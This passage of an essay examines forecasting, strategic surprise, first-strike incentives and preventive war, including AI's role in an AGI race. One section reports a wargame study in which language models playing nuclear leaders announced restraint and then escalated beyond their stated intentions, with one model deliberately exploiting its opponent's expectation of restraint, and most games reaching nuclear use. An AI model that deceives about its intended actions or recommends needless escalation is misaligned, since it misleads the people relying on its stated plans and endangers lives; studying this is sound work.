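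An AI system's record has the same problem. Ten years of accurate forecasts in quiet times show that the system can predict a rival who isn't yet trying hard to fool it. They are much weaker evidence of how it will perform in the week when the rival uses everything it has saved. Axelrod also suggests that better observation could increase the potential for surprise. This could happen if leaders came to trust a new sensor so completely that a way to deceive it became extremely valuable.

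### Can anyone still hide an invasion?

The best argument for optimism is that a large invasion requires preparations that are very hard to hide. Russia gathered more than 150,000 troops around Ukraine, along with fuel, bridging equipment and field hospitals, and anyone could buy satellite images of the camps. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, note that Russia presented the buildup as training, much as Egypt had. In mid-February, Russia also announced that some units were going home. This time the deception failed, at least in Washington, where officials replied that thousands more troops had arrived.

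A visible army shows that a country can attack, but it doesn't show that the country has decided to. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrew many of them. The French and German officials who expected another bluff in 2022 had this precedent, but they were wrong. AI can help by combining troop movements with other evidence of a government's intentions, but a leader may not make the final decision until days before the attack.

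Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasting without ending strategic surprise. Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, cites missing data, deception and politicized intelligence as reasons. These objections are strong, and the cases from 1941 to 2023 support them. He goes too far in saying that the future can't be expressed in probabilities, since the best forecasters and AI systems do this well on many political questions. But he accepts that hours or days of extra warning are valuable, so he and the more hopeful researchers disagree less than his titles suggest.

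Balakrishnan and colleagues compare war to a forest fire. Analysts can measure how dry the wood is and predict where a fire would spread without knowing when someone will strike a match. AI is likely to make it much harder to catch a well-equipped country unaware that a large invasion is possible, but surprise about the time and method will probably remain possible for much longer.

Leaders can know an attack is likely and still suffer badly from this second kind of surprise. Ukraine expected the main Russian attack in the eastern Donbas region and had few troops north of Kyiv. American analysts saw signs of a communist buildup before the Tet offensive in 1968 but didn't expect a major attack during the holiday. In February 2026, the American buildup near Iran was public, yet the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader.

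Smaller attacks give less warning. Hamas needed only a few thousand fighters on October 7, and they started within a few miles of their targets. In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and hit bombers at several air bases. A cyberattack may require no troop movements. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could also produce military breakthroughs inside a data center, where rivals could see almost nothing.

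Copple therefore wants military planners to prepare to act on ambiguous signs instead of waiting for unmistakable warning. The false-alarm calculation supports this for precautions that a country can repeat many times, such as scattering aircraft, filling fuel depots or keeping more troops on duty during a rival's exercises. It doesn't support striking first in response to an alarm, because in an ordinary week half the alarms from even the system that is right 99.9% of the time would be false, and striking on any of those would start an unnecessary war.

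## What happens when rivals forecast each other?

An attacker can exploit a defender's forecasts by behaving predictably until the stakes are high enough, then doing something unexpected. The defender may realize this and prepare for a surprise, and the attacker may in turn expect those preparations. Forecasting is reflexive when each side forecasts the other and may change its plans because of what the other predicts.

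The economist Oskar Morgenstern described the problem in 1928 using a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty wants to kill him. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will hire a faster train and wait there. Holmes can foresee this and get off early, at Canterbury. But Moriarty can foresee that too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover. This reasoning can continue forever, so greater intelligence doesn't help either man.

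### Can a forecast come true after everyone has read it?

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a published forecast about people who will react to it can often be accurate, although Morgenstern's problem seems to imply that it never can. Herbert Simon reached a similar conclusion that year about opinion polls, which can change the votes they are meant to predict.

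Suppose a government publishes the chance that a rival will attack this month. The higher the forecast, the more of its own forces the government puts on alert, which makes an attack less attractive. Suppose also that the chance of attack is 60% if the government publishes a forecast of zero, and falls by 5 points for every 10 points the forecast rises. If the government publishes 60%, the true chance drops to 30%. But if it publishes 40%, the true chance is also 40%, so the forecast is correct even though the rival has read it.

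If publishing a probability *P* makes the true probability *R*(*P*), the forecast is accurate only if *R*(*P*) = *P*. Such a *P* always exists if *R* has no sudden jumps. *R*(0) can't be below 0 and *R*(1) can't be above 1, so *R*(*P*) must equal *P* for some value from 0 to 1.

Holmes's behavior does jump at a threshold. He will certainly get off at Canterbury if Moriarty is likely enough to be waiting at Dover, and will certainly stay on the train otherwise. The game-theoretic solution is for both men to choose at random. In 1944, Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann put illustrative values on capture and escape, and calculated that Holmes should get off at Canterbury 60% of the time and Moriarty should go to Dover 60% of the time. Moriarty would then catch Holmes 48% of the time, and neither could do better by changing his own odds, even if he knew the other's.

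A correct public forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. Governments usually know much less than this about how a rival will respond to a warning. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even for a well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

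Successful warnings also make forecasters look bad. Suppose a government's analysts, using its AI system, privately put the chance of attack at 60%, and publishing that figure halves that chance. There will then probably be no attack, and a government that judges the system only by whether an attack happened would penalize it for a warning that reduced the danger.

### A game with two targets

Defending against an attack can be a guessing game much like Moriarty's. Suppose an attacker can strike site A, which is worth 3, or site B, which is worth 1. The defender can guard only one of them, and loses a site only if the attacker strikes it while it is unguarded.

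| Defender's loss | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes A | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker strikes B | 1 | 0 |

With no foresight on either side, the attacker should strike A a quarter of the time. The defender then loses ¾ × 1 = 0.75 on average by guarding A and ¼ × 3 = 0.75 by guarding B, so neither choice is better. The defender should guard A three quarters of the time, which also makes the attacker's two options equally good. The attacker usually strikes the less valuable site because the defender usually guards the other one.

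Now suppose one side gets an AI system that predicts the other's move. The other side knows about the system and adjusts its odds of choosing each move to limit the damage.

| Who has the system | No foresight | Right 80% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Attacker | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 |

The numbers are the defender's average loss. A defender with perfect foresight lowers this loss by 0.75, but an attacker with perfect foresight raises it by only 0.25, because a defender who knows that the attacker can see its plans can always guard A and give up B.

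The defender's advantage depends on knowing about the attacker's system. If the defender doesn't know and still guards A only three quarters of the time, the attacker takes B when A is guarded and A when it isn't. The attacker then gains an average of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, so secret foresight is worth as much to the attacker as foresight is to the defender.

The two sides can't both have perfect foresight in this game, because the attacker would always strike the unguarded site and the defender would always guard the site under attack. If both have good forecasting systems, the side that can change its plan last has the advantage. Randomizing also protects against prediction, since no amount of data about past behavior reveals how a coin will land. Los Angeles International Airport began using software to randomize its checkpoints and dog patrols in 2007. But randomizing doesn't stop a rival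 from watching where the guards go after the coin toss.

Foresight isn't always so useful to a defender. With two guards, the defender could protect both sites and lose nothing, so neither side would gain by predicting the other. The cost of guarding also matters. If guarding a site costs 2, a defender who foresees the attack will pay to protect A but not B. An attacker who cares only about damage will therefore strike B and cause 1 in damage, the same as the average when neither side has foresight. The defender still benefits because it saves the money it would have spent guarding A unnecessarily. If guarding a site costs 4, more than either site is worth, the defender won't guard anything, so even a perfect warning is useless.

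### When both sides fear a first strike

The two-target game has one attacker and one defender, but in a nuclear crisis either side could strike. Schelling asked whether two sides that prefer peace could reason their way into war. In his example, a homeowner takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, and the homeowner may shoot first because he expects the burglar to think that.

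Suppose a country loses nothing if peace holds, 2 points if it strikes first, and 10 points if it is struck. If the chance that the rival will strike is *q*, the country loses 10*q* points on average by waiting. That is more than it loses by striking first when *q* is above 20%.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). In this example, it is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck. If the rival moved its missiles to submarines that could survive an attack and retaliate, the loss from striking first might be 8. The critical risk would then be 80%, so a country would have reason to strike first only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 80%.

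Adding weapons can have the opposite effect. Ellsberg warned that unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe would make an American first strike more damaging but would be easy for the Soviet Union to destroy. If those missiles increased the Soviet loss from an American first strike from 10 to 20, the Soviet critical risk would fall from 20% to 10%.

Forecasts about the other side's forecasts can push both countries past the 20% threshold for striking first. Suppose each puts the chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own at 15%. That is below 20%, so both wait. But each also knows that the other's warning system might wrongly report an imminent attack, and that the other would then strike out of fear. If the chance of this is 10%, the total risk is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 23.5%. Both sides now have a reason to strike, although neither has seen any new sign of an attack.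 When each realizes that the other has done the same calculation, its estimate should rise much further.

If the chance of an error is 5%, the total is 19.25% and both sides wait. The tipping point is an error chance of about 5.9%. Better AI could therefore prevent a war by making false alarms rarer, but only if each side believes its rival's system is reliable. Even if A's own system is perfect, A may still strike because it doesn't trust B's.

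Leaders sometimes raise the background risk deliberately. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) defines brinkmanship as creating a risk of war that a leader doesn't fully control, in the hope that the rival will back down. Even a system that could read the leader's mind couldn't predict the result, because the leader doesn't know it either. In the example with 5% errors, raising the background risk from 15% to 17% would bring the total risk to about 21% and give both sides a reason to strike.

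Forecasts can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. Palacio-Vera explains the difference by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. If drivers hear that a road will be jammed, many avoid it and the jam may not happen. If depositors hear that others are about to empty their accounts, they rush to the bank and it may fail. Countries that fear a first strike behave like the depositors. If a forecaster trusted by both sides announced a 30% chance that each would strike the other, both would have a reason to strike first.

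A reassuring forecast can fulfill itself in the same way. If both sides believed an announced risk of 5%, both would wait. But a forecaster who could keep the peace by announcing a low number would have a reason to do so whatever the evidence showed. Governments that understood this might stop believing the forecasts.

### AI models on both sides of a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had AI models forecast each other in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

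On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intended action, and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 options described in words, which Payne had ranked on a hidden scale. Complete surrender was −95, a full conventional assault was 80, a limited nuclear strike was 450, and an all-out nuclear attack on cities was 1,000.

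| Model | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Actions within 50 points of announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 | 6% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 | 11% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 | 8% | 50% |

Counting forecasts within 50 points of the outcome as accurate overstates how good they are. Limited sanctions scored 20 points and a ground advance with sustained bombardment scored 70, so a model that predicted limited sanctions could still count as accurate if its rival invaded.

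The models sometimes forecast worst when accuracy mattered most. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several battlefield nuclear strikes, which the game's rule for simulating accidents turned into an all-out attack. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

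Payne doesn't know whether GPT-5.2 built its reputation for restraint on purpose. Either way, the result resembled the saved surprises that Axelrod describes.

Claude's deception was more systematic. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but exceeded them 70% of the time between 200 and 500 points. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's short account of the study, quotes Claude's reasoning before one escalation. Claude predicted that its opponent would "likely expect continued restraint" and escalated to exploit that mistake. Like Moriarty, it acted on a forecast of its opponent's forecast.

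By Payne's count, 95% of the games included nuclear use, and 76% reached threats against cities or worse. The first figure may be slightly too high, because it seems to include every action worth at least 450 points, and two of those actions were only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once by choice and twice through the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions. Nuclear strikes led opponents to de-escalate less than a fifth of the time.

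### Why did the models escalate?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a country that launched an all-out nuclear attack could win if its opponent didn't do the same that turn. Civilian deaths didn't affect the score. In one scenario, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation, so a model that took this literally had good reason to attack.

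In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got very different results from a wargame between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. Giving one country new battlefield nuclear weapons didn't lead to war either. But when League and Dawson told that country's AI player to settle the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear.

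League and Dawson suggest that AI escalation depends on a game's objectives rather than a model's disposition. The policy analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame training data, which they think contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version of their game too few times to settle the question. Their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had players choose from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know how much this difference mattered.

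Payne's results suggest that objectives aren't the whole explanation. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went beyond talk of considering nuclear weapons. Under the same rules, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. The choice of model clearly mattered, and League and Dawson's results suggest that instructions do too. This is worrying because an aggressive leader in a crisis could choose both.

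It is also unclear how much these games reveal about human leaders. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that models are poor substitutes for human players, who hold grudges, forget things and treat survival as the point of the game. Payne cites an earlier study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Cohen's objection is a good reason not to use Payne's games to predict what a president would do. It matters less for predicting what an AI adviser might recommend, though newer models have already replaced the three Payne tested.

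### When simulations change what leaders expect

Simulated crises could influence a real one even if they were poor predictions. Suppose a military staff runs a thousand AI-generated crises and 300 end in nuclear war. That 30% depends on the simulation's rules and the models playing it, but officers may mistake it for a forecast. After seeing nuclear war repeatedly, they may start to plan for it and put forces on higher alert. The rival's AI system might then classify the alert as a sign of attack, and the rival's response would seem to confirm the simulations.

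Generated scenarios could also make ambiguous actions look more hostile than they are. In June 2025, Iran answered American strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, but planned the attack to avoid casualties. Human analysts could recognize this as a sign of restraint, but a system that recorded only the missile attack might generate scenarios in which Iran kept escalating.

This danger is plausible but hypothetical, and vivid depictions of disaster can also make leaders more careful. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him very depressed. Whether a generated scenario has that effect may depend on whether it shows what happens to the people being bombed, as the film did, or measures success by territory, as the models in Payne's games did.

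## When does a forecast of decline become a reason to attack?

A country that starts a preventive war expects its rival to grow stronger over the next few decades and then demand more. This is a longer-term worry than the fear of a first strike, which concerns the next few days or weeks.

Fearon traced preventive wars to the commitment problem, and Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives the clearest account of how that problem leads to fighting. The rising side would rather make concessions than fight, because war is destructive. But it can credibly offer at most everything there is to share today, plus whatever its rival could still gain by fighting later. The declining side attacks if it can get more than that by fighting now.

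### A war in two periods

Country A is strong but declining, and country B is rising. They have a prize worth 100 to divide this decade and another worth 100 to divide next decade. The winner of a war now would take both prizes, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. A has a 70% chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A.

If A keeps the peace, B can give A at most 100 this decade. Next decade, B will concede only what A could get by fighting then. If A's chance of winning has fallen to 30% by that point, A could get 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 20 = 120 to A, and A attacks.

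Both countries could do better than war, which would give A 130 and B 50 on average. If B handed over the whole prize now and another 40 next decade, A would get 140 and B would get 60. But A knows that by next decade B will have no reason to hand over more than 20.

If A's later chance of winning is *q*, peace is worth at most 100 + (100*q* − 10) to A, so war is better for A than peace when *q* is below 40%. This cutoff assumes B keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting next decade. If A could keep those savings instead, the cutoff would be 20%.

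A lasting decline is more dangerous than a temporary one. If there were three later decades to fight over instead of one, war now would be worth 0.7 × 400 − 10 = 270. A would then attack if its chance of winning a later war was below 60%.

A's chance of winning today matters even more than its chance later. With two decades at stake and a chance *p* of winning now, A would attack only if its later chance was below 2*p* − 1. Lowering *p* from 70% to 60% lowers this cutoff from 40% to 20%, and at 50% A wouldn't attack however bad its prospects were. With three later decades at stake, however, A would still attack at 50% if its later chance was below a third. A leader considering preventive war therefore needs to forecast the war as well as the decline.

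Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same logic covers preemptive attacks. When striking first brings a large advantage, a country that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately shifts power toward the rival. In both cases, war follows when the shift is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

Powell admits that shifts this large may seem implausible, partly because a declining state can slow its decline by spending more on weapons. A rising state can also make a better offer if it can borrow money or get help from an ally. Most forecasts of decline should therefore not lead to war.

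### What an exact forecast changes

Leaders never know their later chances of winning exactly. Suppose A's leaders think their later chance is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. The average is 50%, so peace could be worth as much as 140, and they wait. With an exact forecast, they would know which figure is right. Half the time it would be 30%, and they would attack.

If the two possibilities were 20% and 50%, the average would be 35%. Peace would be worth at most 125, so uncertain leaders would attack. With an exact forecast, they would learn half the time that the figure was 50%, and in those cases they would wait.

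| A's possible later chances | Average | Chance of war without a forecast | Chance of war with an exact forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or 70% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% or 50% | 35% | 100% | 50% |

The effect of a better forecast depends on how pessimistic leaders already are. Friedman found in surveys that officials tend to overestimate the likelihood that whatever statement they are given is true. If leaders also overestimate the chance that a rival will overtake them, accurate forecasts should calm them more often than alarm them. But nobody has tested this on forecasts of national decline.

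In Powell's account of 1939, Britain went to war because its forecast of Hitler's aims had improved. In 1938, British leaders didn't know whether Hitler would be satisfied with Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia, so they made concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they grew more confident that nothing they could accept would satisfy him. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Few people think Britain should have stayed uncertain for longer.

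### Watching a rival build a weapon

Nuclear programs are the best-studied source of sudden shifts in power. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that is trying to build a bomb and a rival that can see only some of its progress. Without a deal to stop the program, the rival watches it and attacks only if a bomb seems imminent. Much then depends on luck, including when the program makes progress and when the rival finds out. The rival may be surprised by a finished bomb, or it may start a "mistaken" war against a program that was far from producing one.

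A simplified example shows how a mistaken war can happen. Suppose a program has a 20% chance each year of entering its last stage before a bomb, and the rival's spies have a 50% chance each year of noticing if it has. After one year in which the spies notice nothing, there is an 11% chance that the program has entered that stage anyway. After three such years the chance is 20%, and it levels off at 25%. A rival that attacks at 20% will go to war in the third year without having seen any sign of progress, and it will be wrong four times out of five.

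If AI raised the spies' chance of noticing to 80%, the risk of an undetected last stage would never rise above about 6%. The rival could then be somewhat reassured when its spies found nothing. This is the strongest argument that AI could help prevent such wars, though it assumes the rival correctly judges how good its own spies are.

Debs and Monteiro's model supports the same conclusion, because countries in it may attack without conclusive evidence of a secret buildup. Their main historical example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States invaded partly because it feared that Iraq had a nuclear program, but inspectors hadn't found one, and Iraq turned out to have no active program.

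Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that, in Bas and Coe's model, better intelligence or sabotage meant to discourage one country from seeking a bomb may encourage another to seek one. One possible reason is that a rival confident of detecting the last stage of a weapons program can tolerate the earlier ones, so a government might start a program in order to trade it away. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, notes that some states seem to invest in nuclear programs as much to get a better deal as to get a bomb.

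### Germany in 1914

Germany's decision for war in 1914 is the standard example of a preventive motive. Russia had just adopted a program to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917, and it was building railways, partly with French loans, that would carry troops to the German border faster. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilize, and the railways threatened to make that plan useless.

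Foreign Secretary Gottlieb von Jagow wrote on July 18 that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by sheer numbers. He later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him that spring to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. Yet Jagow also wrote in his July letter that he didn't want a preventive war, but that Germany shouldn't back away if war came. Historians disagree about how much fear of Russia mattered. Some think German leaders wanted to dominate Europe, while others think they hoped to confine the war to Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

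The forecast of decline was partly right. Russia's army was growing quickly, and Russia couldn't credibly promise not to use its new strength. But Germany defeated the Russian armies that invaded East Prussia in August 1914, and Russia collapsed in 1917. The war helped cause that collapse, so the collapse doesn't show how strong Russia would have been after three more years of peace.

Germany's forecast of the war itself was worse. The attack on France failed within six weeks, and Germany lost the war four years later. Moltke had privately warned years earlier that a war with France would be long and exhausting, but the plan still relied on a quick victory. A more honest estimate of the plan's chances might have done more to prevent war than a more accurate forecast of Russia's growth, because a country gains little by attacking early if its odds are already poor.

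### American planning against China's bomb

In the early 1960s, the United States expected China to acquire nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy thought this would be extremely dangerous. Officials studied ways to prevent it, including sabotage and air strikes. In July 1963, Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help stop China or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

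Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a Chinese bomb would change much less than people feared. The American arsenal would remain vastly larger, so China would have good reason to be cautious. He also argued that an attack might delay China's program by only a few years. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

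In the two-period example's terms, Robert Johnson expected America's later position to stay well above the point at which war would be the better choice. His forecast has held up well, since China kept its arsenal small for decades and never used it. But it may not be why the United States didn't attack. The president was seven weeks from an election, the war in Vietnam was growing, and the Soviet Union wouldn't cooperate.

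American intelligence on the program itself was much weaker. An August 1964 estimate concluded that China probably wouldn't test a bomb before the end of the year. Analysts also expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant whose progress they had misjudged. A strike based on their understanding of the program might have left it largely intact.

The most important forecast in 1964 was what China would be able to do with a bomb, not when it would have one. Forecasting tournaments rarely include questions about such long-term effects, because the answers would come too late to score.

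### AI as the cause of the decline

AI could cause the shift in power as well as help forecast it. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Burdette and Demelash (2025) define in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people expect that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting military advantage. A country that expects to come second may then have a reason to attack.

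In their paper for the American research organization RAND, Burdette and Demelash assess this risk using four variables: how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last variable could change A's decision in the two-period example, which assumes that B uses its strength to take everything it can. If A believed that B would still offer it half of next decade's prize, peace could be worth 150 and A wouldn't attack.

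*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, finds that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last (reported in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) reaches a similar result for new military technologies in general. If one side already has the technology, the risk of war rises when its spread would probably cause a big and lasting shift in power. If neither side has it yet, the risk rises when one side has a better chance of getting it.

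After analyzing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low. They also think a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a country with the monopoly has more to gain from fighting now. In the two-period example, a country whose AI gives it a 90% chance of winning would attack if it expected that chance to fall below 80%, while a country without AGI and with even odds wouldn't attack at all.

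This means the most dangerous country may be the one in the lead, which many people would expect to feel secure. It would also have the best forecasts, since it could use its own AI to estimate how soon its rival would catch up.

A little evidence suggests that these beliefs affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran on the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it favored a more aggressive American response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises didn't randomly assign beliefs, though, so participants who already favored tough policies may have been readier to believe in a first-mover advantage.

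### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. The threat is meant to deter any country from trying.

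The logic resembles the peaceful version of Debs and Monteiro's model, in which states don't start a buildup because their rivals would see it and attack. Deterrence then depends on good visibility, a credible threat, and some agreement about what would trigger an attack.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the proposal lacks all of these. It points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's AI would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

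These objections are strongest against bombing. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that such buildings are vulnerable, but hitting a few buildings in small neighboring countries is far easier than disabling the AI industry of a nuclear power. Cyberattacks would be cheaper and easier to deny, but a country that could repair the damage in a few months might carry on. The lack of a clear threshold is a problem for any form of sabotage, because a country can't know how to stay below it and its rival can't easily tell whether it has been crossed.

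### Would the United States and China really fight over AI?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race to build AI far more capable than people. A country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. The paper gives several reasons to doubt that either superpower would attack. Leaders may dismiss such AI as science fiction, an attack might not work, and it is hard to imagine starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

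They also give reasons for concern. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a country might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway.

AI capability is harder to measure than missiles or aircraft, so the two governments could reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. Both might expect to win a war. Or both might think they were falling behind, which would give each a motive for preventive war, even though at most one of them could be right.

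Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing to build superintelligence, at least judging by its public behavior, but they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. A forecast that China will race for AI dominance could therefore help cause that race, much as fear of a first strike can lead to one.

### Should leaders know how powerful AI may become?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from the RAND research that leaders who understand how powerful AI may become could be more likely to attack a rival to stop it. He asks whether experts should inform leaders fully or say little and hope that advanced AI proves stabilizing. He notes that most people would call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he doesn't think that settles the question.

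Experts can probably no longer keep the forecast from leaders by saying little. Rendall and colleagues report that Donald Trump has already proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", so leaders are hearing the most dangerous part. They may hear much less about the reasons for doubt, such as the chance that rivals would quickly copy an advance or that a strike would fail. Silence would also leave them unprepared for the risk of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that disbelief may make preventive war less likely, but they point out that it also leads states to underestimate this risk.

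Uncertainty may restrain leaders who do take AI seriously. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race toward artificial general intelligence") draws on the history of nuclear proliferation and shifts in power. It suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and date of the danger are unclear. The two-period example produces both results, depending on the average forecast. Where uncertainty holds leaders back, better forecasting could remove the restraint. A leader who would wait if AGI might arrive in three years or thirty could act differently if a trusted system forecast three.

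*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on whether uncertainty is helpful. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which countries can't tell what their rivals' AI can do. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because countries would share expectations. Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the race is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which governments have little reason to offer if they think they are about to win. Even countries that agree about a coming shift in power can still have a commitment problem.

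Karl Mueller, another contributor, emphasizes that a country may attack because it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, even if the belief is false. He describes three ways to discourage such attacks. A country can protect its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival benefits for keeping the peace, such as access to the technology. Threatening retaliation is the least reliable way to deter covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

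Protection doesn't require the two sides to agree about AI's future. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Burdette and Demelash likewise suggest spreading AI work across hardened data centers with spare capacity, so that no small group of buildings is essential. In the two-period example, if protection cut an attacker's chance of success from 70% to 60%, a leader whose chance would later be 30% would no longer attack, even if the forecast of decline was accurate.

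## Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike look feasible?

A country can discourage attacks on its data centers by making them hard to destroy, and nuclear powers protect their missiles for the same reason. If a surprise attack could destroy a country's whole arsenal, the attacker would not have to fear nuclear retaliation. A second-strike force, which can survive such an attack and retaliate, removes the temptation to strike first, because even a few surviving weapons could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

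Countries maintain such a force by putting missiles in reinforced silos, hiding them, or building so many that some would survive. The United States uses silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry some missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. AI mainly threatens the hidden weapons, because finding them means picking out a few faint signs from enormous amounts of data.

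### Silos, trucks and submarines

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the figure was about 90%, because navigation and guidance had improved. Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible attack could eliminate even 200 silos.

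They also think hiding is becoming less reliable, though they say finding mobile weapons is still a major challenge. Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms control negotiator, goes further and argues that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of their data, are making it possible to detect retaliatory forces reliably.

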